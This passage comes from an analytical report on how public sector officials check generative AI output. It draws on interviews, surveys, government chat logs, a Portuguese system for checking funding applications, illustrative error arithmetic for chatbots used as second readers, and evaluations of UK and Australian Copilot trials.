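The officials interviewed were guessing at what the public wants. Their guess is plausible, but without evidence from citizens, the interviews can't show whether people care as much about human review of an internal summary as about human review of a decision on their benefits. The officials also didn't all agree that people are the safer choice. "You can't see the bias in a human's head," one participant told Lyu and colleagues, whereas an office can monitor an AI tool for bias.

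### Protecting their own skill

Some interviewees in the European study worried that they might "lose touch" with how tasks are done, and a data scientist admitted to being "very dependent" on AI, "more so than I'd like to admit". The Australians wanted staff to still be able to do the work by hand in case a system fails. They also noticed that experienced officials now use AI to take minutes and write first drafts of briefs, tasks that junior staff used to learn from.

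Preserving staff skills is a weaker reason for checking than it first appears. A caseworker who compares a summary with the file stays familiar with the file but gets no practice in deciding what belongs in a summary. A junior official who only checks AI drafts may not learn what a good brief needs, and will then be worse at checking. Offices could protect skills more directly by having staff do some cases without AI, which would also give them work to compare with the AI's.

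None of the three teams measured anyone's skill, so their findings about it reflect only what people expect or feel. The worry about skill is still reasonable, and unlike the other worries, it would grow if models improved, because officials would rely on them more.

### If models made fewer errors

| Reason | Effect of fewer errors | Kind of check it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Weakens | Comparing statements and figures with the source |
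| Missing local context | Weakens only as far as staff can write the context down | Reading by someone who knows the case |
| Personal accountability | Remains | Reading enough of the file to explain the decision |
| Legal exposure | Liability for false text shrinks, but legal duties to involve a person remain | A review that the office can prove took place |
| Citizens' trust | Remains while the public expects a person to look | A review as thorough as the office says it is |
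| Protecting skill | Grows | Doing part of the work without AI |

An office that checks only to catch factual errors should expect to check less as models improve. If each check takes ten minutes, as in the earlier illustration, and one summary in 50 contains a serious error, staff spend about eight hours checking for each error they find. If one in 500 does, they spend about 83 hours. At that point it makes sense to check the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, along with a sample of the others, and to spend the rest of the time on clients. One of the Australian interviewees said that people always talk about the risks of new technology but not about the risks of carrying on as before.

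The remaining reasons don't justify the same check on every text. Accountability and legal duties matter most for decisions about people, and much less for an internal note that summarises a public report. The case for requiring a person to always compare everything with its source therefore depends heavily on models making fairly frequent mistakes, unlike the case for requiring the person who decides to know the evidence.

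### How common the worries are

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Of these, 68% had used generative AI at work, mainly for office tasks. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read, review or edit documents. Of the users, 79% said it had improved their productivity, 29% said it had increased what was expected of them, and 45% worried about the accuracy of its output.

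The researchers report no question about checking, so the 45% doesn't show how many officials check. People may be unworried because they check everything, because they use AI only for emails, or because they have never noticed an error. More people, over 70% of all respondents, were concerned about security and privacy, which fits the stories about case notes in public chatbots.

The productivity figure has a similar gap, because users gave an overall impression and may not have subtracted the time they spent on corrections. Workplace trials, such as the UK Department for Work and Pensions' evaluation of Copilot, are better suited to measuring productivity after corrections.

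Overall, 29% of users said that more was expected of them, but the share was more than half in South Africa and below 20% in the UK, the EU and the US. South Africans pulled up the average because they made up a quarter of the sample and used AI more than anyone else. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that higher demands may take up the time that AI saves. If so, checking would be easy to cut because nobody sees it, but the survey has no evidence on whether officials are cutting it.

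Only 8% of the UK respondents said they knew of the *Generative AI Framework for HM Government*, which the government published in January 2024. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that guidance exists but fails to reach workers. They may be right, but this figure is a poor measure of whether guidance reaches them. In the same survey, 9% of Americans and nearly 30% of South Africans also said they knew the British framework, so some people probably claimed to recognise a title they had never seen. On the other hand, the framework was written for central government, where only 21% of the UK respondents worked, and the AI Playbook replaced it in 2025. A council employee might answer no despite knowing their own employer's rules well.

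Sixty-five percent of UK respondents said there was not enough guidance on how to use AI. One participant in *Fault Lines* described a policy as long-winded, full of IT jargon and "buried somewhere". Staff who have never found the policy may still check what a chatbot writes, but by their own standards.

The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and did not weight the answers to match each country's public workforce. People who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with digital tools than their colleagues, so the survey may overstate AI use. The questionnaire was in English everywhere, including Poland and Spain, and all the answers were self-reported. The overall 68% also depends on the mix of countries, since use ranged from 55% in the UK to 84% in South Africa. By profession, use was lowest in social welfare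 and housing, at 49%. That group includes many caseworkers, and nearly 70% of its respondents were concerned about bias in AI systems.

In the 2023 survey by Bright and colleagues, 22% of 938 UK respondents used generative AI, compared with 55% of UK respondents in 2025. The two samples are not quite comparable, because the earlier one covered only health, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. But this difference can't explain the full rise, because even among university staff, the heaviest users in 2023, only 36% used generative AI.

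In 2023, 61% of users agreed that they trusted the outputs of the systems they used, and only 32% of respondents said that their workplace had clear guidance. In 2025, 45% worried about accuracy. The trust and accuracy figures don't show that officials have become warier, because they come from different questions and the same person could answer yes to both.

### How often people say they check

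*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the American public, not officials. The team, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025, with a sample that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. They asked an open question about whether people check the results they get from generative AI, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% of respondents wrote that they always check.

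Some of the reasons match those of officials. People check because they have seen mistakes, because the task is for work, or because their employer's policy requires it. "Always as I am responsible for the results," one person wrote. Kelley and colleagues don't report citizens' trust or the protection of skill as reasons, which is unsurprising, since most people don't act for the public when they use a chatbot.

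The answers from people who don't check are more useful, because officials seldom volunteer reasons for not checking in an interview about their work. Some use AI only for things that don't matter much. Others think checking defeats the purpose, like the respondent who was "using AI to be quick" and called checking "an extra step". A few said they checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results. If officials behave the same way, they will check less as they gain experience, and their checking will decline faster as errors become rarer. A caseworker who has read forty good summaries in a row has less reason to open the file for the next one, even if that summary leaves out a fall.

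What people call checking can also involve very little work. Only a quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the result with other sources, and 11% described checking when something looked suspicious or contradicted what the person already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for a suspicious result will miss errors that are hard to spot.

The 75% probably overstates how many people regularly check with any care. Asking people whether and how they check implies that they should, and 28% of the answers were broadly "yes" but gave no indication of how often. Officials may well check more than the public does, because their rules require it, but they also have more reason to say they check. To measure actual checking, researchers would have to record whether officials open the source document, or plant errors in a text and count how many the officials catch.

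## Chatbots as a second reader of officials' own work

The rules and interviews mostly concern people checking AI output. When a chatbot is the second reader, the caseworker reads the 80 pages and drafts the care assessment before uploading the draft with a request such as "list anything here that contradicts the file". The caseworker then accepts or rejects each of the chatbot's comments.

### What the second reader needs to see

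Officials can ask a chatbot to check a draft for unclear wording, errors, gaps or conflicts with a rule. The chatbot needs only the draft to find unclear wording or contradictions within the text, such as two dates for the same hospital stay. It also needs the whole file to find a wrong dose or a fall that the draft leaves out. It needs the current text of a rule to find conflicts with that rule.

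An official who gives a chatbot only the draft and asks "is anything wrong?" will mostly get comments on style and consistency, and may mistake them for a fact-check.

Officials in European administrations told Mikalef and colleagues that they use generative AI to proofread, test ideas and generate alternatives. Software developers at the city of Helsinki use an assistant to review code. One project manager described a model that reads descriptions and user reviews for signs of "non-compliance factors". This is closer to screening than to a second reading, since the official didn't write those texts.

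More often, AI drafts and a person reviews. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes a Brazilian internal control unit where staff had to review every AI-assisted draft in three steps before it went out. Those reviewers are responsible for every sentence the model wrote, while an official who writes the draft and uses a chatbot as a second reader has to assess only its comments.

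### What chat logs show

Chat logs are better evidence of these requests than interviews because they contain the words officials typed. *GovChat* (2026) collects 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026, from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. The researchers obtained the threads through public records requests. They classed 20.2% as policy analysis, 15.8% as contracting and 9.9% as public outreach. Officials also used the chatbots for ordinary office work such as drafting emails.

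These categories describe the subject of a thread, not who wrote the first draft. A contracting thread might begin with "write a tender for road salt" or with "here is my tender, what have I left out?" The shares therefore don't show how often officials ask for a review of their own text. Counting those requests would require sorting the threads by what officials pasted in and what they asked for.

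It may be unclear whose text an official has pasted into a chatbot. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) takes its title from a prompt by the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. When the city needed an ordinance on data centres, the manager looked up regulations that another county had considered. Someone who saw only the pasted text in a log could easily mistake another county's rules for the official's own draft.

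Many requests about existing text concern its wording. In Washington State, numerous city employees had ChatGPT rewrite emails to improve the tone, according to a news report quoted in beSpacific's *Access To Stochastically Approximate Information*. An official who gets a rewrite instead of a list of comments has to compare it with the original to see whether the meaning has changed. The city of Everett is drafting a policy that would require disclosure only when AI does "more than mere language refinement", HeraldNet reports. It can be hard to tell when a rewrite goes beyond refinement. Kingsland's manager, for example, asked ChatGPT to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law", a request about language that could also change what the reader learns.

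*GovChat* also reports that 19% of the legal citations the chatbots generated were wrong. Some of the threads date from 2023, so current models may do better. Still, if a chatbot flags a draft as breaching a particular section of a rule, the official should look up that section before changing anything.

Logs of chatbot sessions can't show whether anyone checked the output afterwards. The Kingsland records cover 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (AI Governance Institute, 2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. The manager said that every ordinance receives human review, and someone may have read the policy closely during those four days and found nothing to change.

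Chat logs also don't record what officials do after a second reading. If a chatbot lists six problems and the thread ends there, a researcher can't tell from the log whether the official corrected all six or none. To find out, the researcher would have to compare the draft from before the chat with the document the office issued.

Researchers never see many of the chats. US federal employees' prompts count as official records only in narrow circumstances (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026, *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*). In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026), a senior UK official says that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones. A few enthusiasts can also dominate the logs that are released. The Kingsland manager's account alone had more than half as many sessions as *GovChat* has threads.

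### Checking 80,000 funding applications

A Portuguese funding programme provides the error counts that chat logs lack. It reimburses households for energy-saving work such as new windows and solar panels, and it received about 80,000 applications with an average of eleven documents each. Officials had to check each application against a list of more than 80 items. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, built a system to do part of this checking. It looks for mismatches in text that people wrote, much as a second reader would, although it checks the applicants' papers before the official does.

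The system used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to extract details such as the buyer's name and the amount from each invoice. It compared them with what the applicant had entered on the form. If the two matched, it marked the item "No Verification Needed". If they differed, for example €1,254 in one and €1,323 in the other, it marked the item for a manual check. About 10% of the documents were in formats the system couldn't handle, and it flagged those for the official to read by hand.

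Marques and colleagues tested the system on 200 applications containing about 7,000 fields to verify. The output was accurate for 88% of the fields, and 76% of the verifications needed no human intervention. The 76% includes obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, on the assumption that an official would notice them at once, so it does not measure accuracy. It is probably lower than the 88% because a correct warning still requires someone to check the documents. With 35 fields per application, officials would have about eight left to check by hand.

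The researchers sorted the system's errors into four types. They used "positive" to mean that an item passed, so a "false positive" is an error the system missed rather than a false alarm.

| Type of error | What went wrong | What the official has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor error | A misspelling, a wrong capital letter or an obviously false alert | Correct or ignore it |
| False negative | The system flagged a mismatch that did not exist | Open the documents and clear the item |
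| Reading error | The model could not read or process a file | Read the file by hand |
| False positive | The system passed an item that contained a real error | Find the error without any warning |

Officials still had to deal with all four, but only the false positives gave them no sign that anything was wrong. Marques and colleagues report that these were rare, but even rare errors add up in a programme of this size. As a hypothetical example, if all 80,000 applications had 35 fields each and the system wrongly passed one field in 1,000, it would miss 2,800 errors. Officials would find them only by checking items that the system had marked to skip.

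The team and the officials prioritized reducing false alerts because each one takes up a reviewer's time. This is reasonable when a missed error means a wrong refund for a set of windows. A council checking care assessments might prefer more false alerts if that meant fewer missed falls.

Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1% after the system was introduced. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and reviewers sent slightly fewer requests for clarification. There was no comparison group of reviewers without the system, so growing experience or an easier mix of applications could explain part of these changes. The productivity gain is also far smaller than the 76% might suggest. Reviewers had other work on each application, and some may have kept checking items that the system had passed.

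Some reviewers also lost confidence in the system after seeing it make mistakes, even though these were typically minor errors or false alerts. Reviewers who had helped develop it were much more positive, and some experienced reviewers estimated that it saved up to 40% of their time.

In a second Portuguese programme, which funds companies that want to expand abroad, the model summarised applications of more than 50 pages. Marques and colleagues scored how closely these summaries matched the reviewers' own, with 1 meaning the same content. The average score was 0.77 for 50 past applications, whose reviewers had worked without AI, and 0.99 for 11 new ones, whose reviewers had the tool. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

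The most likely explanation for such close agreement is that reviewers adopted most of the model's text. If so, the office no longer had two independent readings of those applications. The researchers present the agreement as better alignment, and more uniform summaries may well help an office. But an official who writes before consulting the chatbot keeps at least the first draft independent.

### Comments, silence and false alerts

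Hart and colleagues used Copilot as a second reader of their own report about AI in Australian policy work. They asked it to identify errors and sentences that were long or hard to follow. Copilot found no errors but suggested simpler wording in some places.

The published report still contains slips, such as "conducted in accordance a methodology" and "ensure GenAI adoption of mitigates the risks". The researchers may have added these sentences after Copilot's check, so Copilot didn't necessarily miss the slips. Still, they show why an author shouldn't treat "no errors found" as proof that a text has none. Copilot's wording suggestions were safer to use, because the researchers could judge each one by reading the sentence.

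The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which administers benefits, uses an AI tool called Whitemail alongside its staff to scan thousands of incoming letters and flag those from people who may be at risk of harm. The senior official who spoke to Bowie, under a changed name, defended the tool by saying that "the cost of a false positive is low", while catching someone in crisis is very valuable. This is one official's judgement, given without error rates.

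The reasoning holds over a wide range of error rates, though. Suppose five of 1,000 letters come from people at risk, and the tool flags four of those five letters along with 40 others. Staff who spend three minutes on each flagged letter need a little over two hours to find the four. The fifth person is no worse off, provided that staff still read unflagged letters as quickly as they did before they had the tool. If they start to assume that unflagged letters are safe, missing one becomes much more dangerous.

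Ten false alerts for every real one would be harder to justify when a chatbot comments on a caseworker's draft, because most of the errors there are less serious and the caseworker has to think about each comment.

### Ten errors and two readers

Suppose a document has ten errors and the official finds seven. If the chatbot finds 60% of the remaining three, it catches 1.8 on average and leaves 1.2. If the two readers are independent, meaning the chatbot is just as likely to find an error the official missed as one the official found, the expected number left is the number of errors multiplied by both readers' miss rates, or 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

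That assumption is generous. Suppose the chatbot would find six of the ten errors if it read the uncorrected draft. If five of those are among the seven that the official finds anyway, the chatbot adds only one, and two errors remain. If all six are among the official's seven, it adds nothing. A supplier could truthfully advertise a 60% detection rate in either case. An office needs to know how often the chatbot finds an error that its own staff have missed.

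A chatbot will probably miss some of the same errors as the official whose work it checks. AI reviewers are worse at finding omissions than false statements, and an official who has forgotten the fall on page 61 is unlikely to notice that it is missing. The official and the chatbot may also rely on the same incomplete file. Models may also be biased toward accepting the text they are given. When Marques and colleagues had their model classify companies' planned activities, its answers tended to agree more with the applicants than with the officials who had reviewed them.

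False alerts reduce the benefit further. Suppose the chatbot also makes eight mistaken comments on each document. On the uncorrected draft, six of its 14 comments would be right. After the official has corrected seven errors, fewer than two of about ten would be right, so a careful first reading lowers the share of useful comments. At two minutes per comment, the official would spend about 20 minutes to find 1.8 errors. With the shared blind spots described above, it would take 18 minutes to find one.

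The official may also accept some of the mistaken comments. If one in ten gets through, the document gains 0.8 new errors on average.

| Situation | Errors left on average |
|---|---|
| The official finds 7 of 10 and uses no chatbot | 3.0 |
| The chatbot finds 60% of the other 3 | 1.2 |
| Shared blind spots: the chatbot finds 1 of the other 3 | 2.0 |
| Shared blind spots, and the official accepts 0.8 mistaken comments | 2.8 |
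| The official reads less carefully and finds 5, and the chatbot finds 60% of the rest | 2.0 |

The numbers are invented, and they treat all errors as equal, although a missing fall matters more than nine typing mistakes. But they show that a document can remain almost as faulty after a check by a chatbot with a respectable detection rate, and that the official can be somewhat less careful without making the result worse if the two readers miss different things. With independent readers and no false alerts, the official would have to go from finding seven errors to finding only two or three before the chatbot made matters worse.

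### Whether the extra step is worth it

The best argument for using a chatbot as a second reader is that the official stays responsible in practice as well as formally. A caseworker who has read the file and written the assessment can explain the decision to the daughter.

The caseworker also doesn't have to trust the chatbot when it has no comment on a paragraph, because the caseworker still reads that paragraph. The Portuguese system, by contrast, saves time only if officials rely on "No Verification Needed" and skip those items. A second reader used properly improves the text but takes extra time, so an office can't use the same check to save time as well. Once staff begin to skip their own reading because the chatbot found nothing, they depend on it as much as the Portuguese reviewers did.

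In a busy office, an official who uses a chatbot as a second reader may start to read the draft once instead of twice. Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how readily people rely on machines in this way. The official may also start asking the chatbot to fix problems rather than list them, and then has a machine-written text to check.

In *Generative AI rollout in government*, Sturdy and Dobson argue from their experience of training policymakers that the smartest officials know when to think first and use AI second. This is the opinion of two former senior civil servants, not a test result, but it fits the Portuguese summaries, where reviewers who had the model's version ended up with nearly the same text.

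AlgorithmWatch notes that some advice tells officials to say in the prompt which minister they are briefing. Models may adapt their answers to such details, so an official who wants a chatbot to criticize a draft would do better to leave out the minister's name and their own opinion of the draft.

A second reader makes most sense for documents in which one remaining error could do real harm, and least for routine letters that an official can reread in two minutes. An office can run a small trial to find out whether a chatbot helps with a given type of document. Staff finish thirty drafts as carefully as they would without a chatbot, save them, and then ask it for comments. A colleague who knows the cases marks each comment as right or wrong, and the office divides the time spent by the number of real errors found. If an hour of this work finds only a minor error, such as a misplaced comma,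 the caseworker's time is better spent rereading the file.

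## What workplace trials found about time saved

Chat logs show what officials ask a chatbot to do, but not whether it saves them time. To find out, several governments gave large numbers of staff Microsoft 365 Copilot for a few months and asked them about it. Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams and can search the files and emails its user has permission to open.

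Users in all four trials described here reported saving time. But the evaluators calculated the savings in different ways, mostly from users' own estimates, and none measured how long colleagues and managers spent on the text afterwards.

### Four trials of one assistant

The largest trial ran in the UK from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff, and 7,115 users answered a survey near the end. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group of staff without the tool.

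Two of the twelve organisations also published their own evaluations, so the three British results are not fully independent. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. The department asked licence holders to record every use of Copilot during one week in November 2024, and analysed 300 diaries. It also interviewed 13 users, consulted six colleagues without Copilot and watched 11 people do set tasks.

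The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) is the only one of the four evaluations with a large comparison group. Between October 2024 and March 2025, 3,549 central office staff had licences, but frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, had none. The department surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without Copilot, and interviewed 19 users. Staff got licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through a manager's decision or a colleague's nomination, rather than at random.

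The Australian trial was the earliest. It ran from January to June 2024, and agencies nominated the staff who took part, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary*. The trial distributed about 5,765 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences across 56 agencies, and its final survey had 831 respondents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) summarises the findings.

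| Trial | How it measured time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, cross-government | Users estimated their total saving per day | 26 minutes a day |
| UK, Business and Trade | Users timed each task and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot | From 1.3 hours saved per drafted document to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
| UK, Work and Pensions | Users and non-users reported the time they spent on eight routine tasks | 19 minutes a day |
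| Australia | Users estimated their saving on each kind of task | Up to about an hour a day for some tasks |

### How each trial counted the minutes

The 26-minute average comes from a single survey question. Users picked a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving more than half an hour. Over a working year, 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days, but the agency could not establish what people did with the time.

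In the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade, users recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The department then corrected for two cases, counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the user had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved, first estimate | After counting unused output as a loss | After also counting extra tasks as a loss |
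|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | -0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The saving on images turned into a loss mainly because users discarded so many of them. Most of the saving on editing disappeared because people edited documents they would otherwise have left alone. Counting all of that time as a loss is strict, since the extra editing may have improved the documents, but it makes sense if the aim is to find out whether staff have less to do.

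The Department for Work and Pensions asked users and non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. It compared the two groups using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other recorded factors constant. The estimated saving was 10 minutes a day before adjustment, and between 10 and 12 minutes after adjusting for factors such as grade, age and type of job. When the department also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes.

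The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they like to experiment, so comparing them with less interested colleagues would hide part of the saving. This may be true, but users described their earlier interest in AI only after months of using Copilot, and the department acknowledges that the experience may have influenced their answers. Initial interest was also by far the largest difference between the two groups. The choice between 11 and 19 minutes therefore depends on a weak measure of interest, and it matters more than the margin of error, which was two or three minutes either way.

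The 19 minutes also appear to be an average per type of task, rather than a total for the day. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for searches. They average 19 minutes and add up to 155, or more than two and a half hours. That is hard to believe as a daily total, because only 30% of the same users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The two groups may have differed in ways the survey did not record, or people may be bad at remembering how long they spend on email. Either way, the gap between 19 minutes and the 26 minutes found with a less strict method does not show that the stricter method reduced the saving by about a quarter.

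In the Australian trial, participants estimated that Copilot saved 1.1 hours a day on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts and 0.8 on searches. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights*, the evaluation's chapter on productivity, describes these figures as a likely upper bound because they assume that staff do each task every day.

### When researchers timed the work

Only one of the four evaluations, at the Department for Business and Trade, timed people at work. Six people with Copilot and five without did short set tasks, and an analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

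| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users summarised in less than a third of the time and scored higher. They also made slides faster, but the slides were so inaccurate that somebody would have had to correct them before use. In Excel, they were slower and less accurate, although staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved time on data analysis. Staff also reported in the diaries that it saved 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, on an email, compared with 13 seconds in the timed test.

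With only two or three people in each group, individual skill could explain any of these differences. The department concludes that biased self-reports had only a small effect on its estimates. That conclusion is generous, given how much the diaries and the timed results differ on emails and data analysis.

Volunteers may also overstate the time they save, because those who want to keep the tool after the trial have a reason to report that it helps. The Business and Trade trial offers some evidence against this, because staff picked at random were as satisfied with Copilot as volunteers. But only 18% of the diaries came from the random group, and the department did not publish a comparison of the time the two groups saved. Randomised trials, which decide at random who gets the tool, deal with this problem better.

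The people who answer surveys may also use the tool more than those who don't. According to usage records at the Department for Business and Trade, licence holders averaged only 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. In the cross-government survey, 39% of respondents used it several times a day. The two figures come from different groups, but the difference is a reason not to multiply 26 minutes by 20,000 licences to estimate the total time saved.

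### Whether "time saved" includes checking

Suppose a caseworker needs 40 minutes to summarise a file by hand. Copilot produces a summary in two minutes, and the caseworker spends 15 minutes checking it. The saving is 23 minutes, but a caseworker who doesn't count the checking might report 38.

The three British evaluations did not mention checking in their questions about time saved, judging by how they describe them. The Business and Trade diary asked how long a task took and asked separately about quality assurance, so some people may have included checking in the total and others not. The comparison at the Department for Work and Pensions probably has less of this problem, because someone who reports how long they spend on emails is likely to include the minutes spent correcting them.

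Some Australian participants clearly did count checking. They said that Copilot added time to a task, partly because they had to verify its output. The share of respondents who said this was 7% for slides, 6% for data analysis and for code, and 3% for summaries and first drafts. These percentages understate the time lost to checking, because they include only people for whom checking and other extra work took more time than Copilot saved. Someone whose saving shrank from 40 minutes to ten would still count as having saved time.

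Many participants told the Digital Transformation Agency that they carefully checked Copilot's output because they feared hallucinations, and some read the whole document for errors. They almost always had to edit it for the audience or context, and some said they had to rework it heavily to reach the tone senior readers expected. In a separate survey by Australia's industry department, 60% of participants said they had to make a moderate to significant number of edits. One person told the Digital Transformation Agency that the need to double-check "significantly impacts any time savings made".

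The interviews at the Department for Work and Pensions give the fullest account of why people check. Users consistently reviewed and edited Copilot's text, even when they thought it was good, because they felt responsible for the final product. They trusted it most when it worked from material they already knew. This helps explain why 85% of users rated its summaries of Teams meetings as good or very good. Someone who was at the meeting can check the notes from memory, but a caseworker can't do that with a summary of an 80-page file they haven't read.

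The effort of checking varied widely between users. One person barely had to change the meeting notes. Another went back to check that the results were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the job "manually from the beginning". Users also tended to avoid Copilot for tasks in which they had a lot of experience, so they may have used it more often for work they were less able to check.

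At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact. Another 43% had not, and most of the rest were unsure or did not answer. The 22% depends on how much people used Copilot, what they used it for and how closely they looked, so it is not an error rate. People who only asked it to improve the tone of an email saw no hallucinations. In Australia, most focus group participants had come across inaccuracies.

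Some users at the Department for Business and Trade said they did not check every output, and might not review one thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. Lighter checking saves time at little risk if the text stays with the user.

The diaries also covered how long checking took with and without Copilot. With Copilot, users spent less time checking 51% of emails but more time checking 30% of slide decks. A shorter check could mean that the text had fewer mistakes or that the user read it less carefully. The diaries don't show which, so part of the time saved may come from less careful checking.

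In the cross-government trial, a finance participant complained that Copilot often relied on external data "without built-in verification". A human resources participant worried that errors in grievance cases could harm the organisation's reputation. The Government Digital Service concludes that human oversight was always necessary, but does not estimate how long it took.

All four trials used versions of Copilot from 2024 or early 2025, and the Department for Work and Pensions warns that its findings may not fully apply to newer ones. Models have improved much since then, so staff should now spend less time correcting mistakes. The time it takes to compare a summary with its source depends less on the model, because staff have to open the file even when the summary is accurate.

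### Why an office may not notice the saving

There is little evidence that teams produce more or finish sooner when individual users save time. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings led to higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. However, productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the department consulted only six of these colleagues.

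The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) describes a 14-week trial with 218 staff, part of the Australian government's wider trial. Of the participants who answered the final survey, 49% agreed that Copilot made them faster. The Treasury also asked managers, but of the 49 who replied, 80% saw no effect on the timeliness of their team's work and 59% saw none on its efficiency.

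This result contrasts with the wider Australian survey, in which about 65% of managers thought that Copilot had improved their team's efficiency and quality. Those managers answered a survey of trial participants, so many probably used Copilot themselves, while the Treasury surveyed managers specifically about their staff. The Treasury's managers may also have had little to see, because most participants there used Copilot two or three times a week or less, and managers seldom watch the tasks it sped up, such as finding a document.

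Even when staff do save time, queues do not necessarily get shorter. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of users who saved time put it into other tasks, and about 60% used it to improve their work or plan ahead. Interviewees mentioned projects that they would otherwise not have had time for. The public may benefit from those projects, but applicants waiting for a decision benefit only if staff spend the time on cases. Some of the saved time also comes in pieces too short for working on a case, such as five minutes on each of five emails rather than 25 minutes at once.

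Checking can also shift from the user to someone else. Suppose five caseworkers each save 26 minutes a day by drafting with Copilot, or 130 minutes in total. Their manager countersigns two documents a day from each of them. If each document takes the manager ten minutes longer because the caseworkers no longer know the files as well, the extra checking takes 100 minutes a day. The office then saves only 30 minutes a day overall, but a survey of the five caseworkers would still show a saving of 26 minutes each.

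None of the trials measured such a transfer, so its size is unknown. Using AI could also save colleagues time. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions no longer had to ask colleagues for help, and thought this saved them time too.

Managers who want to give AI drafts more scrutiny need to know which drafts are AI-generated. In a survey partway through the Australian trial, 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's output, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. This may be because the output is well written, but it means those managers must either check all drafts more closely or trust them all equally.

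Staff could tell their managers that they had used AI, but the rules on doing so were unclear or little known. Participants at the Australian Treasury wanted to be open about using Copilot but did not know when or how to say so. The Department for Business and Trade had a standard disclaimer for work done with AI. Some people added it during the timed tasks, but nobody mentioned it in the interviews.

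The best argument for the tool is that it doesn't have to save much time to pay for itself. The Treasury estimates that a mid-level official would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of the licence. The estimate leaves out training and the time other people spend checking, but many users could lose most of their apparent saving and still meet that threshold.

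For some tasks, the saving is also large enough to leave time for a good deal of checking. An experienced Treasury official normally spent six or seven hours comparing three suppliers' quotes against set criteria. With Copilot it took less than an hour, including cross-checking and corrections. If a colleague spent another hour comparing the result with the quotes, most of the saving would remain. The extra check would be sensible, because a cross-check that fits into an hour can hardly be as thorough as six hours of work.

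### Longer letters from the public

People now use chatbots to write to public bodies, and these letters can take officials longer to read and answer. The trials also leave out this extra time.

Several Welsh councils have reported AI-assisted complaints in recent months. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) cites Rhondda Cynon Taf's annual report on complaints about adult and children's services, which notes an increase in complaints probably written with AI. *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the council has changed its complaints policy in response.

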